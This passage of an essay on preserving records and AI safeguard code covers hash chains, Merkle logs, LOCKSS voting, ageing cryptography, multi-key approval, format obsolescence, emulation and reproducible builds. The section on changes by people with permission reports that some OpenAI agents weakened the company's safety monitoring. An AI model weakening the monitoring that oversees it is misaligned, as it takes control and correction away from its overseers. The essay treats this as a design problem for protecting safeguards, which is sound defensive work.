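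Writing a second program to manage some of the copies costs at least as much as writing the first, and the archive has to fix bugs in both for as long as it runs. The two programs could still fail together if the specification contains a mistake or if they share a part that nobody thought about, such as the library that computes the checksums.

Keeping copies with different operators protects against accidental deletion, bankruptcy and enemies of a particular owner better than any other kind of diversity does. It also makes a record harder to change, because every operator has to accept each amendment, and for a while some will hold the old version of the rules and others the new. If the record is secret, each operator is another possible source of leaks. Formally independent operators may also lose interest in the same decade, for instance if the AI system that the rules describe goes out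 of use everywhere.

Sites can easily stagger their updates. If five sites install a new program one week apart, a fault that appears at once, as CrowdStrike's did, harms only the first. After the 2024 crash, CrowdStrike promised to release such updates in stages. The drawback is that the last site goes an extra month without fixes for known security holes. Faults that take longer than five weeks to appear still reach every site, and some appear only on a particular date. Many older programs count the seconds since 1970 in a 32-bit number that runs out on 19 January 2038, and copies of such a program installed years apart would fail in the same second.

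Only copies off Earth would escape a catastrophe that reached every site on the planet. Companies that land cargo on the Moon have quoted prices of around a million dollars a kilogram, so a ten-gram disc carrying a page of rules would cost about $10,000 to deliver. The non-profit Arch Mission Foundation sent a library engraved on thin nickel discs to the Moon in 2019, but the lander crashed.

Suppose a lunar copy has a one in a million chance of being destroyed each year, the Earth copies together have the same chance, and people would take 1,000 years after a catastrophe to recover and fetch the lunar copy. The record is lost only if the lunar copy also fails within those 1,000 years, so the combined risk is about one in a billion a year. The lunar copy raises the record's chance of lasting a billion years from practically zero to about 37%. This assumes that people recover at all, remember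 the disc exists, and replace it whenever it is lost in normal times. Nobody would scrub the lunar copy, so it also needs a durable medium, such as the glass and tungsten ones that have been tested.

All copies come from the same source text. If the drafters leave the "not" out of its line about the monitor, every site will preserve the mistake and every checksum will match. Amendments raise the same problem later, because the operators have to accept changes from somebody, and the channel that delivers a proper amendment to every site could also deliver a mistaken or hostile one.

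## Whether an archive can withstand deliberate tampering

Random damage rarely reverses a record's meaning. If two bits flip at random in the 24,000-bit example page, the chance that they turn "not" into "now" is about one in 288 million. But someone who wants to reverse the rule can choose those two bits and change them in every copy they can reach.

A checksum gives little protection against deliberate tampering, because anyone who can rewrite a file can usually rewrite the checksum stored beside it. The file will then pass every later integrity check. Storing copies at distant sites doesn't help if one administrator's password opens all of them. An attacker can also wait for the clean backups to expire. If an archive keeps each backup for 90 days, a one-word change that goes unnoticed for 91 days will be in every remaining backup.

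An archive can try to prevent tampering or only make it detectable. Most cryptographic methods do the latter, like a seal on a medicine bottle that shows whether someone has opened it. To restore an altered file, the custodian still needs an unaltered copy stored where the attacker could not reach it.

### Hash chains and newspaper notices

In 1991 Stuart Haber and Scott Stornetta asked how to prove that a digital document had existed on a given date and had not changed since. A service could sign and date each document, but its clients would have to trust it never to backdate one. If somebody stole the service's secret key, all its earlier time-stamps would be in doubt.

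They used a hash function instead, which is a strong checksum such as SHA-256, designed so that nobody can feasibly find two files with the same result. The service computes a hash for each new record from the record itself and the hash before it, so that the hashes form a chain:

```
link 1  =  H(start, record 1)
link 2  =  H(link 1, record 2)
link 3  =  H(link 2, record 3)
```

The effect shows up in a toy version that computes each link by multiplying the previous link by seven, adding the total of the record's letter codes, and keeping only the last three digits. Record 1 is either "not" (total 337) or "now" (total 340), as in the earlier checksum example, and the other two records have totals of 500 and 250.

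| Record | Link with "not" | Link with "now" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 337 | 340 |
| 2 | 859 | 880 |
| 3 | 263 | 410 |

Anyone who wrote down the number 263 can later tell that something in the chain has changed. A forger could defeat this toy hash by lowering the total of record 3 from 250 to 103, which brings the last link back to 263. Nobody knows a practical way to find such a compensating change when the chain uses SHA-256 instead.

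The forger can now only recompute every link and hope that nobody kept the old ones. To prevent this, the service publishes a recent link somewhere it can't later be changed. Surety has run such a chain since 1995 and prints its hash in the New York Times, according to Decentralized Thoughts' *The first blockchain or how to time stamp a digital document* (2020). To change a record from 1995 without detection, a forger would have to alter copies of the newspaper in libraries around the world.

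According to Haber and Stornetta's *Cryptographically Secure Digital Time-Stamping to Support Trust Management*, the scheme depends on the hash function and the reliable availability of certain hash values. If nobody keeps the newspapers, nobody can check the chain. A time-stamp also does not show that a document was the official one. A drafter could time-stamp both versions of the rule about the monitor on the same day, and both certificates would be valid.

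### Merkle trees and public logs

To check one old record in a simple chain, a reader has to recompute every link from that record to the published one. A Merkle tree, which the cryptographer Ralph Merkle devised in the late 1970s, makes this much shorter. The custodian hashes each record, then hashes the results in pairs until one hash, called the root, is left:

```
                 root = H(A, B)
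              A = H(a, b)     B = H(c, d)
hashes of records:   a    b        c    d
```

To prove that the third record belongs to the tree, the custodian hands over the record and the hashes d and A. The reader computes c from the record, B from c and d, and the root from A and B, then checks that the result matches the published root. The number of hashes in a proof grows with the logarithm of the number of records. With a billion records, each proof needs 30 hashes, which take up 960 bytes.

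The largest use of this idea protects websites. In 2011 an intruder at DigiNotar, a Dutch company that vouched for the identity of websites, issued false certificates for Google and others. Google engineers then designed Certificate Transparency, a set of public logs built as Merkle trees. The main browsers now reject a new certificate unless it comes with evidence that a log has accepted it, so a forger has to leave a public trace. Outsiders can also check that a log's latest root covers every entry that an earlier one did, so the log's operator can add entries but cannot quietly remove them.

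These logs have two weak points. An operator could show one tree to a victim and a different one to everyone else, so readers or independent witnesses have to compare the roots they have seen. The entries also reveal tampering only if somebody checks them. An institution could log every version of its page of rules at almost no cost, and it could log the hash of secret safeguard code without revealing the code. Outsiders would then know that the code had changed on a certain day, but not how.

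### Libraries that vote

Logs do not repair anything. LOCKSS, short for "Lots of Copies Keep Stuff Safe", is a system that started at Stanford University to do both jobs. Each library keeps its own copy of the journals it pays for on a cheap computer, and the computers check one another by voting. The protocol that Maniatis, Rosenthal and colleagues (2003), in *Preserving Peer Replicas By Rate-Limited Sampled Voting in LOCKSS*, designed works roughly like this:

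1. At intervals, a library invites a sample of other libraries to vote on one piece of content, and sends them a fresh random number.
2. Each voter hashes its own copy together with that number. A voter that had thrown away the copy and kept only an old hash could not answer.
3. If nearly all the votes match the library's own copy, it does nothing. If nearly all of them differ, it fetches a repair from one of the voters.
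4. If the result falls in between, the software raises an alarm and a person investigates.

Suppose a library with a good copy takes ten votes. It replaces its copy if three or fewer agree with it and raises the alarm if four, five or six do. If an attacker's computers always vote for a false text and the library picks its voters at random, the odds in each poll are these:

| Share of possible voters the attacker controls | Library replaces its good copy | Library raises the alarm |
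|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 in 110,000 | 1.3% |
| One third | 2% | 42% |
| One half | 17% | 66% |

A patient attacker would avoid the alarm by voting honestly except when he controlled at least seven of a poll's ten voters. The deliberately slow pace of voting limits the damage. At four polls a year, an attacker with a third of all voters would corrupt a given library's copy about once in 13 years, and that library's next poll, three months later, would very probably restore the correct text.

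The attacker's best plan is therefore to behave well for years, until his computers fill the libraries' lists of possible voters. Maniatis and colleagues simulated attackers of this kind, giving them unlimited false identities, perfect coordination, full knowledge of the system's settings, and the ability to seize many libraries at once through a flaw in shared software. Even some very powerful attackers, working for many years, had only a small probability of doing irrecoverable damage before the system detected them. This result is encouraging, but the simulated attackers used only strategies that the designers had thought of.

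Someone who cannot corrupt the libraries might try to exhaust them with requests. *Attrition Defenses for a Peer-to-Peer Digital Preservation System* describes how LOCKSS limits this. A library considers poll invitations at about the rate it sends out its own, and favours libraries that work at a similar pace. It calls polls at a fixed rate whether or not earlier ones failed, so an attacker gains nothing by making them fail. These limits slow repair, so ordinary faults last longer.

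LOCKSS libraries do not try to reach a single verdict, which would be harder. Leslie Lamport, Robert Shostak and Marshall Pease proved in 1982 that if participants must agree by exchanging unsigned messages, more than two thirds of them must be honest. They called this the Byzantine generals problem. Suppose there are three sites, A, B and C, one of which may be lying. A tells C that the rule reads "now", but B tells C that A said "not". Either A told them different things or B is misreporting A, and C cannot tell which. With a fourth site, each honest site can take the majority of three reports, and all the honest sites reach the same answer. Tolerating two liars requires seven sites, and tolerating f liars requires 3f + 1.

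Signed messages remove the limit, because C could then see that A had signed two contradictory statements. But a signature depends on a key that its owner has to keep secret, possibly for centuries, so Maniatis and colleagues avoided long-term secrets.

### How the protection ages

Hash functions have failed before. Ronald Rivest published MD5 in 1992, and in 2004 Xiaoyun Wang and colleagues produced two different inputs with the same MD5 value. By 2008 a team had used the flaw to forge a certificate that all common browsers trusted. SHA-1, published in 1995, failed in 2017, when researchers at Google and the Dutch institute CWI made two PDF files with different contents and the same SHA-1 value.

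Collision attacks produce two files designed together to have the same hash value. Finding a new file that matches an existing one is far harder, and nobody can do it in practice, even for MD5. An outsider therefore cannot swap an old page for a false one with the same MD5 value. But the person who drafted the page could prepare a matching pair, get one approved and substitute the other later. Such pairs contain stretches of apparent nonsense, which are easier to hide in a PDF than in a page of plain text.

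Researchers found a collision in MD5 after 12 years and in SHA-1 after 22. SHA-256 has no known collision after 25 years. If hash functions typically lasted 17 years, the average for MD5 and SHA-1, a custodian would have to replace the archive's hash function about 59 times in 1,000 years.

The owner of a digital signature signs with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. In the two most common systems, RSA and elliptic curves, a large enough quantum computer could work out the private key from the public one. Someone with that key could sign a false page and give it any date, so genuine old signatures would stop being evidence. Hash functions would be weakened much less, since the best known quantum method would cut the work of matching a given SHA-256 value from about 2^256 steps to 2^128. In 2024 NIST issued its first standards meant to resist quantum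 computers. One of its two signature standards, ML-DSA, relies on the difficulty of problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions), and the other, SLH-DSA, relies only on hash functions.

### What AI systems found in 2026

AI systems are now finding mathematical weaknesses that human experts had missed. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack on HAWK, a signature scheme intended to resist quantum computers. HAWK had survived two years of expert review, according to Birch's *AI and Crypto, Friends and Foes* (2026), and its designers withdrew it from NIST's selection process after the discovery. SC Media's *AI model discovers cryptographic weaknesses in HAWK and AES* (2026) reports that recovering a key for the smallest test version took 3 hours and 42 minutes on one 96-core server. The attack also cut the estimated strength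 of a larger version from 128 bits to at most 108, which makes that version about a million times easier to break, though breaking it is still impractical.

Aumasson (2026) gives that figure in *LLMs won't break symmetric crypto* and finds the rest of Anthropic's work somewhat reassuring. Claude made an attack on seven of the ten rounds of AES, the standard cipher, 200 to 800 times faster, but it found no attack on the full cipher. Like AES, SHA-256 scrambles data in many rounds, so this is mildly good news for hash chains.

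A sound hash function can still be used in a faulty design. Naskrecki (2026), in *AI Grinding for Fun and Cryptanalysis*, used AI agents to break eight published constructions. The faults were in the constructions, not in their underlying mathematical assumptions. In one construction, two readable messages of equal length produced the same hash, so a signature on either would also be valid for the other.

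The most serious news came in December, when Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers, testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies told the US government and are withholding the methods. They said that the weaknesses did not affect NIST's new standards, and that they would finish moving their systems to those standards in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than planned.

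Outsiders have had to guess which systems are weak. On 2 December 2026, the US National Security Agency (NSA) published an advisory telling operators to list certain algorithms in their systems. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, inferred from the choice of algorithms that 256-bit elliptic curves, which many signatures use, are probably broken or much weaker than experts had thought. Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, is less sure, because the agency's earlier guidance already left those curves out. SMBlog's *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (2026) notes that in 2005 the NSA urged people to move from RSA to elliptic curves. The new advisory still accepts RSA with long keys as a stopgap, so a custodian who followed the 2005 advice and chose a smaller curve may have moved to a weaker system.

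In the same week, Anthropic published work on the lattice mathematics behind ML-DSA, one of the replacements. According to Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, the company said that the work posed no practical threat but had left it somewhat less confident in that mathematics over the long run. NIST (2026) reviewed the work and said it remained confident in its standards. For a record meant to last centuries, the company's long-term doubt matters more than the absence of a practical attack.

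### Renewing the evidence

A custodian can preserve old evidence by renewing it before the cryptography protecting it breaks. *Evidence Record Syntax (ERS)*, IETF standard RFC 4998, describes how. Suppose a service signed a time-stamp for the example page in 2026, and experts expect its signature scheme to fail by 2045. In 2040 the custodian has a new service time-stamp the page and the old time-stamp together, using a stronger scheme. A reader in 2060 can then see that the 2026 signature already existed in 2040, when nobody could have forged it.

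Brandner and Hunter (2004) explained in *Evidence Record Syntax (ERS)*, an early draft of the standard, that if only the time-stamp's own algorithms are ageing, the custodian can hash and stamp the old time-stamp without accessing the records. If the hash function that covers the records is ageing, the custodian has to read and hash every record again. This takes no noticeable time for the example page, but for a collection like the Library of Congress's it could take as long as a full migration.

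Renewal fails if it comes too late, and a custodian may not know that it is late. Anthropic and OpenAI reported their discoveries, but an intelligence agency or a criminal group that found the same weakness would have reason to keep it secret. The custodian can allow for this by signing each record with two schemes based on different mathematics and printing its hash on paper. A forger would then have to defeat all three. If a renewal is missed anyway, the record may be undamaged, but nobody will be able to prove it from the signatures.

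### The British Library and the Internet Archive

In one of the best-known recent attacks on a digital collection, a criminal group called Rhysida got into the British Library's network in October 2023 without breaking any cryptography. The group copied about 600 gigabytes of files, encrypted much of the system and destroyed some servers to hinder recovery. The Library refused to pay a ransom, and the group published the stolen files, which included personal details of staff and readers.

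The Library reported in March 2024 that it had secure copies of all its digitised and born-digital material and of the catalogue records describing it. But it had no working systems to restore them to, because much of its old software could not run on new, secure equipment. A searchable version of the main catalogue came back online in January 2024, and some other services stayed offline for more than a year.

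In October 2024 attackers broke into the Internet Archive, took the account details of about 31 million users, and posted a taunting message on its website. They reportedly got in with an access token that had been in an exposed file for almost two years. Another group flooded the site with traffic at the same time. The Archive took its services down and restored the Wayback Machine, its collection of old web pages, within about a week, though it could not save new pages at first. The Archive's founder, Brewster Kahle, said that the stored data was safe, so the Archive did not need to rebuild the collection from a backup.

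There is no sign that the intruders altered any archived page, but outsiders would find this hard to confirm. The Archive publishes MD5 and SHA-1 hashes of its files but stores them alongside the files, so someone who could change a file could perhaps change its hashes too. Anyone could have checked for alterations if the Archive had deposited a daily Merkle root with a few libraries.

### Changes by people with permission

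Safeguard code in live use is harder to protect than an archived page because someone has to be able to update it. The usual check is the developer's signature, which fails if an attacker alters the code before it is signed. In 2020, investigators found that intruders had added hidden code to network software while the American company SolarWinds was building it. SolarWinds then signed the software, and about 18,000 customers installed it.

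An attacker can also earn permission to make changes. From 2021, someone using the name Jia Tan contributed useful work to XZ Utils, a free compression program included in most Linux systems, and became one of its maintainers. In early 2024 they added a hidden way into computers that used the program. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, found it within weeks because logging in to one of his machines took half a second longer than it should have.

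Software agents can now also have the access needed to change safeguards. OpenAI disclosed in October 2026 that some of its AI agents had weakened the company's safety monitoring. Any rule about who may change a safeguard therefore has to cover software agents that work with a staff member's permissions.

Public logs can also make authorised changes visible. Apple's Private Cloud Compute runs AI requests from Apple's phones on the company's servers. Apple records the software for those servers in a public log, and a phone will send data only to a server that proves it is running logged software. An AI company could log its safeguard code in the same way. Outsiders would learn of every change, but if the code is secret, they could not judge whether a change was an improvement.

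### Locks and corrections

Stronger protection would prevent changes altogether. In the strictest mode of Amazon S3's Object Lock feature, nobody, including the account's owner, can delete or overwrite a file before a preset date. The owner can get around this only by closing the whole account. The lock would defeat an intruder who had stolen an administrator's password, and it would have limited several of the accidental deletions described earlier.

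An archive that nobody could alter would also preserve mistakes. In 2017, many users of the cryptocurrency Ethereum kept their money under the control of a shared program that nobody could edit. A user experimenting with the program accidentally destroyed it, which froze about 514,000 ether, worth around $150 million at the time. Because nobody could repair the program, the owners have never got the money back. If the drafters of a value specification left out a "not" and nobody could amend it, that error would be permanent too.

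Requiring several people to approve each change is a compromise. Suppose five people hold keys, and over some period each has a 10% chance of being bribed or robbed of the key and a separate 10% chance of dying or losing it, independently of the others:

| Approvals required | Attacker can force a change | Nobody can make a correction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 41% | 0.001% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.9% | 0.9% |
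| 5 of 5 | 0.001% | 41% |

A middle rule does well on both counts, as long as the institution replaces lost keyholders promptly. The internet's domain name system uses such a rule. At each of two sites, staff can use the master key only when at least three of seven keyholders attend. In February 2020, a failed safe lock delayed a signing by several days. The odds in the table are also too optimistic if all five keyholders work for the same company and answer to the same manager.

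Archives can avoid much of the conflict between allowing corrections and preventing tampering by never overwriting anything. The custodian keeps the old version in locked storage and adds the corrected one, with a date and the approvals. An attacker may try to bring back an old version with a known flaw, which will pass every check because it is genuine. To prevent this, the system must identify the version in force, for example by refusing any version numbered lower than the last one it used. The stored number then needs as much protection as the text.

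An institution can also set different requirements for different changes. It might let any one of five keyholders shut the AI system down, but require four of them and 30 days' public notice to relax a rule. Deciding which changes relax a rule is difficult. Engineers who narrow a monitor because it raises too many false alarms may be repairing it or weakening it, and the keyholders would have to understand the code well enough to tell which.

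## Whether old files and programs can still be read and run

A record can pass every checksum and signature check and still be useless because nobody has software that can interpret it. Archivists call this format obsolescence. Jeff Rothenberg, a computer scientist at the RAND Corporation, warned of it in *Scientific American* in 1995 and at greater length in *Ensuring the Longevity of Digital Information* (1999). He joked that digital information lasts forever or five years, whichever comes first. He imagined his grandchildren searching his attic in 2045 and finding a CD-ROM and a letter explaining that the disc held the key to his fortune. They could read the letter but probably not the disc.

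### What it takes to read a file

Even if a drive can still read an old disc, it recovers only a string of bits, and the same bits can stand for many things. Rothenberg gives the example of 00010101, which could be the whole number 21, the 21st letter of the alphabet (U), the fraction 1.3125, or the answers to eight yes-or-no questions, with 0 for no and 1 for yes.

The instructions for decoding a file cannot all be stored in the file, because a reader must already know how to read the first of them. Suppose a file begins with a four-bit number that gives the length of each character code. A reader who takes the first four bits, 0111, gets 7. A reader who takes five bits, 01111, gets 15 and splits up the rest of the file wrongly. Somebody therefore has to explain the first step outside the file, in a form that people can read unaided.

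Besides its encoding, a file has a format, which sets the rules for headings, tables and links. Only certain programs can read a given format. Those programs need an operating system, which in turn needs a particular kind of processor. If any one of these is missing, the file is unreadable even if every bit is correct.

The example page of rules needs very little of this if the institution stores it as plain text. The standard code for English letters, which dates from 1963, has only 128 entries, so an engraver could cut the whole table into the same metal sheet as the page. If the page were saved as a word-processor file, reading it would depend on everything Rothenberg listed.

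### Converting files to newer formats

Most archives planned to convert files to a newer format before the old one became obsolete, a strategy called format migration. Rothenberg objected that every conversion can lose something. A spreadsheet converted to a table keeps its numbers but loses the formulas that connect them. If the drafters of the example page had repealed a rule by striking it through, converting the page to plain text would remove the line but keep the words, and the rule would appear to be in force.

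Losses from converting files accumulate. If an archive converts its files every ten years, and each conversion loses 1% of the remaining structure, only about 37% remains after 1,000 years. If the archive also discards the originals, nobody can tell what was lost. Rothenberg compared this to an archaeologist accurately translating all three texts on the Rosetta Stone into English and then throwing the stone away, which would lose the key to the hieroglyphs.

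Keeping the original file prevents most of the damage that builds up over repeated conversions, because each new conversion can start from it. In 2005 the LOCKSS team at Stanford demonstrated a system that stores only the original and converts it when a reader requests it. Someone must still know how to read the original format when that request comes.

Tadic warned in 2026 that a storage medium might last 500 years while the files on it became unusable. Her remedy is to retrieve the obsolete files, convert them, store the new versions and mark the originals as superseded. An archive on write-once glass would have to write new plates each time it converted files.

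### Imitating the old machine

Rothenberg preferred emulation, in which software imitates an old computer so that the original program can open the original file. Mistakes in an emulator do not damage the stored file, and someone can write a better emulator later. An error made while converting a file to another format is permanent if the archive keeps only the converted version.

An emulator is also a program written for the computers of its day, so it will eventually need emulating too. If each layer runs ten times slower than the one beneath it, and the custodian adds a layer every 30 years, the original program runs 100,000 times slower after 150 years. Rothenberg expected future computers to be fast enough to make up for the slowdown. According to Rosenthal (2015), archives were unconvinced by emulation because they thought, correctly at the time, that setting up an emulator took more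 skill than most scholars had.

Raymond Lorie of IBM proposed a way to avoid the stack of emulators. In *Long-Term Archiving of Digital Information* he asked how people in the future could run a viewer for a multimedia file, a design program or even a popular game. His answer was a "universal virtual computer", which Lorie and van Diessen (2005) set out again in *UVC*. Engineers would describe this machine in writing, but nobody would ever manufacture it. Archives would store each file with a small program, written for the machine, that extracts the file's contents and labels them. People in the future would then have to imitate only that one machine to read any of the files.

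A program for such a machine can be very simple. This one starts with x at 8, n at 3 and the total at 0:

```
1  add x to total
2  subtract 1 from n
3  if n is above 0, go back to line 1
4  print total
```

A reader who works through the test program by hand gets 24. If the machine they have built also prints 24, that is some evidence that they understood the description, and a few hundred such tests would be good evidence.

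IBM's design had unlimited registers (the slots where a processor holds the values it is working on), each of unlimited size. In *The cuneiform tablets of 2015*, Nguyen and Kay (2015) thought it far too complicated, because the description ran to dozens of pages and building the machine would probably take weeks. They designed a simpler machine called Chifir, which they could describe on a single page and a programmer could build in an afternoon. They intended it to run Smalltalk-72, a 1972 programming system that Kay had helped create.

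The Norwegian Computing Center's *Long-term storage of digital information* describes a similar plan for film. The plan uses a simple imaginary machine and puts several explanations of it, in ordinary text and diagrams, on the same film as the data.

All of these schemes require somebody to write a decoder for every format now, for readers who may never come, and Rosenthal regards the universal virtual computer as a diversion from the practical job of emulating real machines. That objection is strong for a national library with a billion files but weak for an institution with one page of rules and a few programs, which could feasibly have each program rewritten for a machine whose specification fits on one page.

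### The archive standard

OAIS, the main international standard for archives, uses the term "representation information" for everything a reader needs to turn bits into something understandable. Dal Libraries' *Representation information* gives the example of FITS, a format for astronomical images. The representation information for a FITS file would include the published FITS standard and a dictionary of any terms in the file that the standard does not define.

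The explanations an archive keeps also need explaining, so it has to set a limit. Under OAIS, it can leave out what its intended readers already know, but it must add more explanation when their knowledge changes. An archive that serves astronomers today, for example, can assume they know what a telescope is.

The current version is the third edition, ISO's *Space Data System Practices* (2025). According to Dublin Core, it is identical to the text that the space agencies' standards committee issued in December 2024. The new edition calls for archives to state preservation objectives, so that people can test whether the material is still understandable. It also describes techniques besides migration and adds a "preservation watch" function to an archive's planning. The standard sets out an archive's responsibilities but not how to meet them, so an archive could comply and still choose a poor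 emulator.

### How often formats have died

Rosenthal thinks Rothenberg described a problem that the web largely solved. Rosenthal (2010) argued that no format in wide use since 1995 was likely to become obsolete, and asked critics for a counterexample. At a digital preservation conference that year, he asked whether anyone in the audience had been forced to convert a widely used format to keep it legible, and nobody had. He accepted that many formats from before 1995 need "software archeology", and that games and copy-protected material pose mainly legal problems.

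Rosenthal's explanation is that a popular format has too many users for any developer to abandon it cheaply. He pointed to the Unix file system, which after 30 years could still read every disk it had written, although disks had become a million times bigger (Rosenthal 2009). Similarly, when a journalist ran the 1993 web browser Mosaic in an emulator, it could not display modern web pages well, but modern browsers could easily display pages from Mosaic's time.

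In *Formats over Time*, Jackson (2012) tested the two views on more than 2.5 billion files that crawlers collected from the UK web between 1996 and 2010. He found 47 formats that had been around for 15 years. If formats died at random after five years on average, only about one in 20 would last that long. Each year since 1997, about six new formats had appeared and about two had disappeared. All six versions of HTML, the language of web pages, were still in use in 2010.

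Jackson concluded that the results supported Rosenthal, but he warned that every such collection has its own biases. He also counted files without trying to display them, so a format could have stayed on the web after the software that could open it had disappeared. The web mostly holds popular formats, so a file in a laboratory's private format would not appear in his survey. Rosenthal (2010), in *Format obsolescence*, agrees that rare formats do become obsolete.

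Some people may still be able to read a format when those who need the file cannot. Jackson (2011) noted in *Format Obsolescence and Sustainable Access* that he could compile an old program from its source code, but most people could not. In 2012 a patient in Worcestershire asked to see an eight-year-old scan of his heart. The hospital still had the file, but its computers could not read the format. Producing a picture would have cost a couple of thousand pounds, and the patient went without one. By Rosenthal's standard the format was not obsolete, since someone could still read it for a fee.

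Flash, a once widely used web format for animations and games, is now obsolete. It ran in nearly every browser in the early 2000s, but a single company controlled it, first Macromedia and then Adobe, which bought Macromedia in 2005 and ended support for Flash at the end of 2020. Rosenthal's *I Rest My Case* (2020) treats Flash as a test of the two remedies. For years nobody could name a format to which archives could convert Flash files, because a Flash file behaves more like a program than a document. Adobe offered a conversion in 2016, but it was expensive and fragile.

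Emulation did better. The Internet Archive (2020) built an emulator called Ruffle into its website so visitors could play old Flash works in an ordinary browser. It admitted Ruffle was less than 100% compatible, and one reader doubted it could run works written in the later version of Flash's programming language. Rosenthal thinks much of the material is lost anyway, because archives that relied on migration had mostly not collected it.

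He also has an economic argument for waiting. Suppose converting a file costs a dollar, and there is a one in ten chance that anyone will ever need it converted, 30 years from now. At 4% interest, the expected cost of waiting is about three cents in today's money, so an archive that converts everything now pays about 30 times too much. This is persuasive for a large collection. It is less so for safeguard code, because the sum is trivial either way and the format is probably one that few other people use, which is the kind most at risk.

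### Rebuilding the Domesday software

The BBC's Domesday discs of 1986, rescued just in time, also show how hard it can be to recover a program. The rescuers disagreed about what to save. The CAMiLEON project, run from Leeds and Michigan, wrote an emulator that reproduced the original experience, including slight faults in the pictures. The National Archives wanted the best possible pictures on a modern system. Ariadne's *Domesday Redux* compares this to the argument over whether to play Bach on the harpsichord or the piano.

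Adrian Pearce spent 16 months making the modern version of the Domesday system. He had a working original that had been in storage at the University of Brighton, but no technical documents. Copying some files to a PC took more than 50 hours, and the strain broke the old computer's main circuit board. He then worked out the structure of about 300 megabytes of data by studying the raw codes, with help from data-structure textbooks of the period. He also had to tell apart British, Irish and French map references, some of which looked the same but referred to different places.

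Pearce and his co-authors thought the working original was invaluable because they could compare the new system with it. They did not recommend the method for routine use. CAMiLEON's manager, Paul Wheatley, warned in innovations-report's *CAMiLEON* against thinking that a long-lived medium was enough to preserve anything. Anyone can now explore three of the discs online in an emulated 1980s computer, according to *The BBC Domesday System*.

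### What AI changed in 2026

The work that took Pearce 16 months would probably take much less time today. Programmers write source code, and a program called a compiler turns it into the machine code that a processor runs. Companies usually sell only the machine code. For years, hobbyists have used "matching decompilation" to try to recreate the source code of old video games. They write source code that they think the original programmers might have written, compile it with the same compiler, and compare the result with the game's machine code byte by byte.

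Decompiling a moderately large game used to take a group of volunteers years. On 15 October 2026 decomp.dev, a website that tracked these projects, announced that it was closing because AI had made the work so easy that the community had fallen apart. Koebler (2026), in *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down*, quotes the site's administrator, who wrote that the latest models greatly speed up the work if people guide them and review the code.

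Heumann's *500+ Billion Tokens Later* (2026) describes one such project, in which AI agents worked for three months on rebuilding a first-person shooter. (Tokens are the words or parts of words that an AI model reads and writes.) He does not name the game, and he blames "corporate America" for the disappearance of two earlier posts. Tom's Hardware's *Dev used AI agents and more than 500 billion tokens* identifies it as Call of Duty: Modern Warfare 2 (2009) and reports that 83% of its functions now match the original byte for byte.

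TechSpot's *Decompilation on Steroids* attributes the speed to having the original compiled code to check against. This check also makes the results reliable. If a rebuilt function compiles to exactly the same bytes as the original, the processor will do exactly the same thing with both, whether a careful engineer or an unreliable AI model wrote the source. Functions longer than a few dozen bytes will not match by chance. When a function does not match, people can only compare its behaviour with the original's on the inputs they try.

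Even a perfect match does not recover everything. These two lines of source code compile to the same bytes:

```
if (a > 5)       b = 0;
if (alarms > 5)  monitor = 0;
```

The compiler throws away the names, so the match cannot show whether the line switches off a monitor or a lamp. An AI model may guess the names well from the rest of the program, but no one can confirm them from the bytes.

People have also begun to use general AI models to read old ciphers. AFP reported in *'Mixed feelings'* (October 2026) that they had solved dozens that autumn. The engineer Carter Church used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to read an enciphered 1809 letter to one of Napoleon's generals in six hours.

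A decipherment can be checked without the original text, because a wrong key almost always gives nonsense. Claude Shannon worked out in the 1940s how much text this check needs. A cipher that swaps each letter of the alphabet for another has 26! possible keys (26 × 25 × 24 and so on), or about 2^88. Because English is predictable, each letter of the message cuts the number of wrong keys that still fit by a factor of about 2^3.2, or roughly nine. Dividing 88 by 3.2 gives about 28, so a message longer than about 28 letters normally has only one sensible reading. Ciphers with more possible keys need longer messages. If a code uses 412 for one general and the number appears only once, the surrounding text may fit several generals equally well.

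An interpretation of an old record cannot be checked when there is neither an original nor a known language to compare it with. After more than a century of work, scholars still cannot read Linear A, the script of Minoan Crete, because the texts are short and nobody knows the language. A computer file with an unlabelled column of numbers could be as hard to interpret. An AI model would produce a plausible explanation of what the numbers measured, and nobody could show that it was wrong.

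A custodian can prevent this by storing something to check against. For a program, that means keeping the source, the machine code, and a plain-text list of inputs with the correct output for each. By the rule of three explained earlier, if a rebuilt program gives the right answer on all 3,000 recorded cases chosen at random from normal use, it probably fails on fewer than one in 1,000 similar cases.

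### Running a program exactly as before

Safeguard code has to make the same decisions on new hardware as on old. Readers can tolerate shifted margins in a document, but a small change in this code's decisions could matter a great deal.

Programs that only turn an input into an output are the easiest to preserve. Gladney (2004), who extended Lorie's work, thought the hardest were programs that do several things at once, depend on timing, and interact with the physical world, as a robot's software does. A program that monitors an AI system and stops it in time would belong in this group.

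An unaltered program can fail because a newer processor runs it too fast. Many programs written in the early 1990s with a tool called Turbo Pascal began by counting how many times the processor could run a short loop in about a twentieth of a second. On processors faster than about 200 megahertz, the count became too large for the space reserved for it, and the programs crashed on starting, even though their bits were intact and the processors could execute every instruction.

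A program can also fail because its surroundings have changed. In 1996 the first Ariane 5 rocket destroyed itself about 40 seconds after launch. Its guidance software came from Ariane 4 and ran as it always had, so a perfect emulator would have reproduced the failure. The new rocket moved sideways faster, and one measurement no longer fitted in the 16 bits set aside for it.

Custodians also need to know that the program they run came from the source code they have read. Two people who compile the same source usually get slightly different files, because compilers record things like the date and the names of folders. Developers can make a build reproducible by removing these differences, so that anyone who compiles the same source with the same tools gets an identical file. Several people can then compile the source independently and compare checksums. More than nine tenths of the packages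 in Debian, a widely used version of Linux, can be built this way. The method would have exposed the changes that intruders made to SolarWinds's software during compilation, if someone had rebuilt it on a clean machine.

A reproducible build can still be compromised if the compiler has been tampered with. In 1984 Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, explained how a compiler could secretly add a back door to the programs it compiles, including every later version of itself, with no trace in any source code. One defence is to build everything from a program small enough to check by hand. In 2023 developers of GNU Guix, another version of Linux, built their whole set of basic tools this way, starting from a program of 357 bytes. Printed as code, that program is about a quarter as long as the example page. It works on only one family of processors, however, so future custodians would need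 such a processor or an emulator of one.

### Why the same weights can give different answers

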